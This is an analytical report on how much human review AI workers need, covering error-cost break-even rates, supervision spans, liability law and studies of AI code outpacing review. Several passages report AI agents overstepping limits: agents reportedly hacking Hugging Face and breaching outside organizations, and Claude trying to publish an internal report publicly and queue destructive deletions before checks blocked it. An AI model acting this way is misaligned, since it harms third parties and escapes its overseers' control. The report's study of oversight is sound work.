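Customer service meets several of these conditions, and firms have let AI answer customers without a person reading each reply. Suppose a reviewer takes an average of 2 minutes to check each reply and another 2 minutes to correct a wrong one, while an error that gets through leads to a 12-minute phone call. The break-even error rate is then 20%, so even a mediocre chatbot should run unattended. If the error is instead a wrongly closed account that takes ten hours to sort out, the break-even rate is 0.33%, one-sixtieth as high. The same chatbot may therefore need review for some kinds of question but not others.

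Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In early 2024 it said its chatbot did the work of about 700 employees and, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, expected it to add $40 million to annual profit. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. The chatbot had handled routine questions well but had done badly with those that needed judgment.

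This reversal was smaller than accounts of it tend to suggest. The recruitment began as a pilot with only two people, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. Klarna found that some questions needed a person, but it kept the chatbot for routine ones. Its total workforce has fallen from about 7,000 in 2022 to 3,000, and Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

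Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster. In July 2025 it cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising and staff were working overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and said it hadn't adequately considered "all relevant business considerations", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* attributes the extra calls to the bot's poor performance, which goes further than the bank did. Repeat calls would suggest that errors had got past the bank's checks, and a firm that counts only the calls its bot handles could mistake those calls for higher demand.

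Other firms divided the work from the start. At Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, a chatbot handles about 47% of customer enquiries, and the company retrained many of its customer-service staff as interior design advisers. IBM's AskHR resolves 94% of routine questions from the company's own employees and leaves the rest to people. These figures measure the share of questions the AI finished, not the share it answered correctly. None of the four firms gives an error rate or the cost of a wrong answer in these accounts, so we can't tell from them whether any firm stopped checking at the right point.

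Surveys suggest that large staff cuts were uncommon. IT-Online's *Customer service jobs lost to AI are coming back* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Most had kept their headcount steady while serving more customers. Gartner also predicted that half the companies that blamed AI for job cuts would rehire for similar work by 2027, but this forecast shouldn't count as evidence of failure.

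In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% across all industries said their organization had eliminated a role because of AI and later rehired for it. Of those, 38% said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Robert Half earns money when firms hire, and the survey doesn't show how many jobs came back. But the 38% figure is consistent with firms leaving out the cost of oversight when they decided to cut roles.

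Customers are also imperfect checkers, since they often ask because they don't know the answer. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), putting the loss back on the airline, which had chosen not to check the chatbot's answers.

### Rare, very costly errors

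An average value of c can be badly wrong when a few errors cause most of the damage. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors waste an hour each and the other wastes a million minutes, or about eight years of full-time work. The average is about 1,060 minutes, which makes the break-even error rate 0.48%. A firm that studies its first 100 errors has a 90% chance of seeing only one-hour errors, in which case it will put the break-even rate at 10% and stop checking far too soon.

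Audits don't solve this. If every escaped error lost the firm 1,000 hours, the break-even error rate would be about 0.008%, and showing that an AI model was below it would take about 36,000 audits that found no errors. Lijo's model also assumes that the firm cares only about average cost, so a firm that a single error could bankrupt should be more cautious than the model implies.

It is usually more practical to limit what an error can do. A customer-service agent that can refund at most $50 can't make a million-dollar refund, however badly it misreads a request, although many copies could still make many small ones. The firm can also require a person to approve larger refunds and let the smaller ones run unattended. These limits have to hold even when the AI worker behaves unexpectedly, and two incidents in 2026 show that they may not. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*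 (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, and that California sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests, and according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

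### What the law requires

A firm may have to keep people involved even where it calculates that checking isn't worth the cost. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an AI agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as justice or education. A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries would normally be outside both groups.

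The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules suit agents, because agents are meant to work largely without people. A supervisor who can stop a system but is responsible for hundreds of copies of it may formally satisfy the rules and still notice very little.

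Liability works differently. It makes firms pay for errors after they happen, which raises the c in their own calculation. In the earlier example, a firm liable for all 600 minutes instead of 60 would have to keep checking until the error rate fell below 0.85% instead of 10%.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does some of this. From 9 December 2026, it treats software and AI as products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that courts will consider how a product learns after release and what its updates do. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. Updating a model may therefore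 change a firm's legal exposure as well as the model's error rate.

The directive covers injury and some damage to property and data, but ActuIA points out that it doesn't cover lost money, which is what most office and customer-service errors cost. Contracts and national law govern liability for those losses. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to fill such gaps, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Ganado Advocates, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring liability rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

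Elsewhere, courts are applying older law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 US ruling that allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its AI screening tool made it an agent of the employers who used it. The paper also argues that a firm can't escape liability by calling an AI agent unpredictable, because published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, and a firm that deploys one ought to take precautions. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for controlling agents, and they may overstate what courts will demand.

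The California case could test how much oversight a developer owes the public. The state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a small sum for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

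## How many AI workers can one person supervise?

The supervision span, the number of AI workers one person can keep productive, depends on how long each worker can work without attention and how much attention it then needs. Robotics researchers worked out this relation in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once:

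**fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort**

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after the operator turns away. Interaction effort is roughly how long the operator then has to spend on it. If an AI worker runs for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's time, the fan-out, or the number of workers one person can supervise, is (50 + 10) ÷ 10 = 6. While the person deals with one worker, the other five are running.

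Doubling the running time to 100 minutes raises the fan-out to 11, but only if the worker still needs 10 minutes of attention. If the longer run produces twice as much to read, the fan-out stays at 6. Olsen and Goodrich saw the same problem with instructions. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but its operator could lose more time writing the orders than the robot's independence saves.

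In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the relation by having students search mazes with simulated robots. Each student had 18 robots and competed for prizes. Students kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a route around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, students kept an average of 9.1 planning robots active. The estimated effort per interaction was about the same for all three types, so the gain came from robots working longer alone. A smaller screen, which forced students to scroll, cut the average for planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

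Tripling the speed of the simplest robots lowered their fan-out, the number one person can operate at once, from 2.5 to 0.9, because faster robots reached obstacles sooner. Faster AI workers also come back sooner with questions or finished work, so one person can supervise fewer of them, although each gets more done.

The formula tends to overestimate large spans. With the bouncing robots, each interaction took about 40% more effort when students ran 4.4 robots than when they ran 1.6. Olsen and Wood think this is because the operator has to notice which robot needs help and remember what it was doing. They also found that people stepped in before a robot needed help, either because they saw trouble coming or because they didn't trust the robot.

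### Reviewing everything or only failures

Counting running copies of an AI can be misleading when they work much faster than people. On GDPval's tasks, GPT-5 ran for a few minutes and an expert took almost two hours to review the result, so one reviewer could keep up with about 1.04 copies (the fan-out). Yet a single copy does several people's work. The spans below therefore count AI workers as if each worked at human pace.

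A supervisor who reviews every output at GDPval's review fraction of 27% can oversee 3.7 AI workers (1 ÷ 0.27), however good the model is.

The economist Luis Garicano described an arrangement without this limit in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers handle the common problems themselves and pass the ones they can't solve to a specialist. If h is the specialist's time per failed case, as a share of the time a worker spends on a task, then:

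**span = 1 ÷ (h × failure rate)**

If h is 0.2, a failed one-hour task takes 12 minutes of the supervisor's time. Fifty workers with a 90% success rate fail five of their 50 tasks each hour, which takes up the supervisor's full hour. At a 99% success rate, 500 workers would produce the same five failures.

| Success rate | Span if a person reviews everything | Span if a person sees only failures |
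|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 50 |
| 99% | 3.7 | 500 |

The middle column leaves out time for repairs, which would lower its figures further. The last column counts only failures, and even small routine duties reduce its figures a lot. If writing the instructions takes 2% of the time a task would take by hand, the span at 99% success falls from 500 to 45. If the supervisor also reviews one in twenty of the apparently successful outputs, the span falls to 28.

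### Do AI workers know when they have failed?

A span of 50 or 500 is possible only if AI workers recognize and report their failures. Suppose they report only half, and raise false alarms on a tenth of the tasks they get right. If a false alarm takes as long to deal with as a real failure, the span at 90% success is 36 instead of 50, and 5% of all outputs are wrong without anyone knowing. At 99% success the span is 48 instead of 500, because false alarms take up 95% of the supervisor's time. At that point, a more accurate model barely increases the span unless it also raises fewer false alarms.

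There is little evidence on how well agents judge when to ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

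An agent that recognizes a vague request may still miss errors in its finished work. Claude's most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a request (13%), ask for access (12%) or get approval (11%). None of these is a warning that completed work may have failed. People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), so they were often dealing with problems the agent hadn't raised. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups.

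Reid and colleagues report that current models often misstate their confidence. Agents used inside Anthropic have also kept going when they should have stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A separate automated check blocked the actions in both cases.

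None of this gives the share of failures that agents report, which is the number that matters most for Garicano's formula. I would therefore treat a span of 50 as a calculation about an ideal worker, not a staffing plan.

A firm can also have each person supervise more agents by making the agents ask for help less often. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents hand a case to a person when staffing is tight. A higher threshold lets the same staff cover more conversations, but some customers who need a person won't reach one.

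### Waiting for the supervisor

A fan-out of 6 assumes that AI workers need help one at a time. In practice, several may need it at once, and all but one have to wait. Factories have the same problem when one mechanic looks after several machines, and a standard queueing model gives the average wait.

The table applies this model to AI workers that, on average, run for 50 minutes and then need 10 minutes of attention. Both times vary randomly, and the supervisor does nothing else.

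| AI workers | Running on average | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 47% | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 4.0 | 81% | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 4.9 | 98% | 42 minutes |

With six workers, only four are running on average, one fewer than the fan-out formula implies. Adding four more workers raises that average by less than one and triples the wait for the supervisor. The average cannot exceed five however many workers are added, because every 10 minutes of the supervisor's attention allows only 50 minutes of work.

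If two supervisors share 12 workers, the average wait falls from 14 minutes to 10, because a worker can go to whichever supervisor is free. This helps when any supervisor can answer any question. Two engineers with separate projects would gain less, since each would have to learn the other's project first.

Wang and colleagues study what agents should do when they share one person's attention. In their model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search existing records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. In one example, a procurement manager's agents each handle a purchase, and an agent may not know how long a delivery is allowed to take.

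Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask a person for help sooner than an agent with nothing else to do. The busy agent can work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from that work. The idle agent may be better off searching first, since it might find the answer without interrupting anyone. In one of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A firm that judges its agents by how rarely they ask questions may therefore slow them down.

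The effect can be similar when agents keep searching after they ask a question and withdraw it if they find the answer. In another example, this raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%, but slightly lowers the total cost because the task finishes sooner.

The person also has to decide which question to answer first, and the best choice depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let the AI worker on A search the records, because that worker will probably find the answer and leave the person free for the third task. A fixed priority score for each question can't produce both choices.

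Wang and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. For example, if the manager is available half the time, the second of two stalled tasks waits two extra periods on average. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the rule's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18 to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

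These simulations assume that every human answer is correct and that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed, so real gains from better scheduling may be smaller. Even a 31% saving is small compared with the difference between reviewing everything and seeing only failures.

### Vehicles per remote assistant

Robotaxis come closest to Garicano's arrangement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it needs information, an assistant offers advice, and the driving software can reject the advice.

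The ratio of 43 cars per assistant includes parked cars. Waymo's fleet covers over four million miles a week, so if the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are driving at any time, or 17 per assistant. At that ratio, assistants can spend an average of at most about 3.5 minutes on each hour of driving. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so they have less than two minutes per ride. They probably spend less than that, because a company that wants quick answers has to keep some staff free for busy periods.

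According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. The senator also asked for any internal policy on the ratio of operators to vehicles, but Aurora's reply gave no ratio. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company has many vehicles per operator because the vehicles rarely need help or because each request takes only a few seconds.

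Vehicles also have a fairly safe way to wait for help. Aurora told the senator that if no assistant responds, its truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. An AI worker that pauses to ask a question can be just as harmless, but one that pauses halfway through changing a customer database may not be.

Help from a person can also introduce errors. According to federal investigators cited in the senator's report, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Garicano's formula assumes that the specialist resolves every case correctly, so it would count this case as a success.

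Waymo's ratio is probably too optimistic for most office work. An assistant may be able to judge a blocked road from a few camera images, but someone fixing a failed software task may need to read hours of earlier work. Published ratios for other robots are much lower than Waymo's, ranging from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

### Agents per engineer

An OpenAI researcher supervises far fewer agents than a Waymo assistant does cars, but the number is growing quickly. Gear Live (2026) reported in September that agents logged about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person worked. In November, the figure was 5.7.

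Even 5.7 workers is more than the 3.7 whose output one person could fully review at GDPval's rate, and the gap is wider if agents work faster than people. Researchers must therefore be reviewing much faster than GDPval's graders did, or leaving some of the work unread. Both are plausible. For example, agents spend some time monitoring experiments, and a person can ignore most of that output unless something goes wrong.

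OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

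How much interventions reduce the span depends on how long they take, which OpenAI's figure doesn't include. Suppose half of all six-hour tasks need one intervention and nobody checks the finished work. One person could in principle support 144 workers if each intervention takes five minutes, but only 12 if it takes an hour. If the supervisor also reviews every result at GDPval's rate, those spans fall to 3.6 and 2.8, because the final review takes much more time than the interventions.

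Anthropic reportedly has roughly 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. We can't calculate how many agents each person supervises from this figure without also knowing how many supervisors there are and how many of the agents are helpers started by other agents. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so staff can evidently start agents faster than they can check the agents' code.

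### How people approve and interrupt agents

Supervision is still close to one-to-one in most sessions with a coding agent. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. If the user then needs 45 seconds to read the result and reply, one person can keep two agents busy. The longest runs, about one in a thousand, exceeded 45 minutes in early January 2026. If each of these runs needs five minutes of attention afterward, one person could keep about ten such agents busy.

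By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (each stretch of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to intervening when something looked wrong.

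Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If interventions and sessions took about as long as before, one person could have handled about 1.6 times as many sessions by December.

Requiring a person to approve each action takes up their attention but may catch few dangerous actions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested what happens when one isn't. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their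 own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was using the study to justify an automated alternative. Still, a person who supervises more agents will see more requests, so reviewing each one could become less effective.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated alternative the default for new sessions on most of its plans. A separate program decides whether to allow each action, and the user has to resume approving actions only after the program blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says business customers who use this mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with. The gain is small compared with the spans that Garicano's formula implies, perhaps because approving actions was never the main demand on users' time.

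Users pay much more attention to plans than to individual commands, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Reading a plan takes a few minutes, and rejecting a bad one can prevent hours of wasted work. A supervisor with many agents probably gets more from reading ten plans than from approving several hundred commands.

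## What happened when AI output outgrew human review?

Software companies keep a record of nearly every change to their code, so researchers can follow AI-written work from first line to finished product. A developer saves work as a commit, a small bundle of related changes. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared program. Now and then the team packages the program as a numbered release for people to install.

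If reviewers limit output, faster coding should lead to many more pull requests, longer waits and few extra releases. The large studies published in 2026 mostly show this pattern, although a shortage of reviewers isn't the only possible cause.

### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and submit a pull request. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the adoption year may have been using AI privately.

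The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no separate figure | 30% |

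The last column adds the three effects, so it describes a hypothetical developer who adopts every kind of tool. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the other figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

These figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. The least active developers gained the most. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%, half the headline figure.

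Only 16% of Claude Code adopters had published a release in the eleven weeks before they adopted it, and the release figures leave out everyone else, including anyone who used AI to ship a first product. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while Codex users showed no measurable increase.

People may adopt a tool because they are about to be busy, which would make any tool appear to increase coding. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and on Docker, a tool for packaging software. In the long run, commits rose by 14% with GitHub Pro and 23% with Docker, far less than the 109% with interactive agents. Busy periods therefore explain at most a small part of the increase in coding.

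### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next. A value this low means extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort.

A simplified example has only two inputs, code and human effort, with equal weights. Both start at 1:

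**output = ((code⁻³ + human effort⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)**

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the code term drops to zero and leaves output at the cube root of 2 times its original level. Once code is plentiful, supervisors limit output, and doubling human effort almost exactly doubles it.

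The 26% ceiling shows how the limit works but isn't a forecast, because it depends heavily on the assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited code would double output, and with an elasticity of 1 or more there would be no ceiling. If the elasticity stayed at 0.25 but code had 90% of the weight instead of half, the ceiling would be a gain of 115%. In the full model, code passes through five such steps before release. With equal weights at every step and no AI help after the first, unlimited code would raise releases by about 1%, well below the 30% in the data.

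The elasticity is also weaker evidence for a human bottleneck than it may seem. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by fitting their model to the shrinking gains in the first table. They assumed that unreviewed AI output is worthless and that human effort at later stages is fixed. Anything else that makes the gains shrink, such as a lack of users for new software, would also produce a low elasticity.

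### A company that asked for twice as much

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the internal records of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without a spending cap. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

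The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Developers were active on only about one more day a month.

Spending on AI rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer, about a 20-fold increase, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The 20-fold figure overstates the growth in total AI use because it leaves out the costs of Cursor, another tool that developers were switching from. Even so, each additional pull request required far more computation than before.

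The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so these shares imply that the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Careful review thus grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Total output could grow faster because the company let more work through without careful review, and the number of pull requests that no person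 reviewed rose about ninefold.

Pull requests that still got a careful review took longer. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. He and colleagues attribute that fall to pull requests that bypassed careful review rather than to faster reviewers.

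How much of the extra output AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. After removing company-wide trends, He and colleagues attribute a 46% rise to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Their estimates of the average effect over the whole period range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest are too imprecise to rule out no effect. The company also had unusually good conditions, with many new projects and unlimited tool budgets. In code from before 2022, the gain was small and might have been zero.

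### Longer waits at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, looked for the same changes across more than 700 software companies. Their data, from 2021 to March 2026, cover over 700,000 employees and 300 million work events such as commits. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they identified when each company began using AI assistants or agents and compared the changes that followed at companies that adopted them at different times.

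After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished software by how quickly companies completed the tasks and larger features listed in their project-tracking systems. That rate didn't change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of the tasks.

The average pull request took 10.48 days, up 49% from 7.03, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* adds that reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for changes, and that the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%.

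The average number of open pull requests equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If 23% more arrive and each stays open 49% longer, that average rises by 83%, for example from ten to about 18.

But each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests, since pull requests rose 23%, the number of reviewers rose 14%, and the researchers found no significant change in total employment. That increase could still cause much longer waits if reviewers were already close to their limit, as happens when too many AI workers share one supervisor. Rework is an equally plausible cause, because the 10.48 days from submission to merge include the time an author takes to fix a rejected pull request as well as the time it waits for a reviewer.

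A finding of "no significant change" in finished software also doesn't rule out an increase. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.25, 23% more pull requests would raise output by about 9%, which a study could easily miss. So Chen and Stratton's result is compatible with the 30% rise in releases on GitHub, where coding increased far more.

Most of these companies relied on automated review much less than the company He and colleagues studied. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that 80% of them used some AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23% of review comments. Comments per pull request rose by 35% after companies adopted agents. If this count includes AI comments, people may have written barely more comments per pull request than before.

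Companies that sell software tools also report growing pressure on human review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which tracks engineering work for its customers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. Both companies benefit when customers worry about this problem, so their numbers add little to the academic studies.

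### Did the code get worse?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster software development and people who want someone accountable at every step. If careful review prevents many failures, the company that cut back on review should have had more failures.

He and colleagues found no sign of this. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, a merged change fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of an AI-labeled pull request, its author was about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests. The increase for new features was almost as large, so these authors seem to have been submitting more work in general rather than spending extra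 time on repairs.

The check counted only fixes by the same author, so it would miss fixes by colleagues. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Agents may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing defects in new AI-written code, but the data aren't detailed enough to tell which.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human-written ones from some of the same projects. The sample contains 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

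| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people in how often developers reverted their work. The share of pull requests merged also matters for oversight, because reviewers spend time on rejected work that nobody will use. More than half of Copilot's pull requests were rejected or still open.

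Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The pull requests themselves were also five to eight times as long as the other agents', so a long wait may mean that reviewers put off large jobs rather than lack time.

These results are weak evidence about which agent writes the best code. People chose which tasks to give each agent, and may have given Codex easier ones. The method finds reverts by searching for commits that mention a revert and touch the same main file, so it can count a revert of somebody else's change and miss a rewrite that doesn't mention a revert. The data also stop in July 2025 and include only 459 pull requests from Claude Code, so they are of little use for judging current agents.

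In a separate University of Chicago study, companies that made Cursor's agent the default merged 39% more pull requests without a significant rise in short-term reverts, according to LeadDev. That comparison included only 24 companies that used the agent and eight that didn't.

Stable revert rates suggest that some human review was unnecessary. Many reviews that ended in approval without comment probably caught few problems. Carefully reading a small change with good tests may not be worth the time. The firm's automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

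But the revert rate would also stay roughly stable if careful review works only about as well as it did in experiments. Suppose a careful review, meaning one with written comments, catches half of the defective pull requests it covers, and a silent approval catches none. When careful reviews fall from 39% of pull requests to 21%, the share of defective ones that get through rises from about 80% to 90%. A revert rate of 2% would then rise to about 2.2%, and ordinary month-to-month variation could hide that change.

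Reverts also reveal only errors that somebody notices and decides to undo. A security hole may stay open for years before anyone exploits it, and code that nobody understands becomes a problem only when someone has to change it. He et al. therefore claim evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a slower one. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold, because developers made many more changes and a similar share of them were reverted.

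### Would more reviewers have helped?

The best evidence that review limited output comes from the company studied by He and colleagues, which relaxed its review process. Waiting times fell overall as more pull requests skipped careful review, but those that still went through it remained slow. If something else had caused the delay, such as slow testing systems, skipping review would have made little difference. This shows only that review limited how fast code was merged, as the researchers had no data on whether customers got more useful software.

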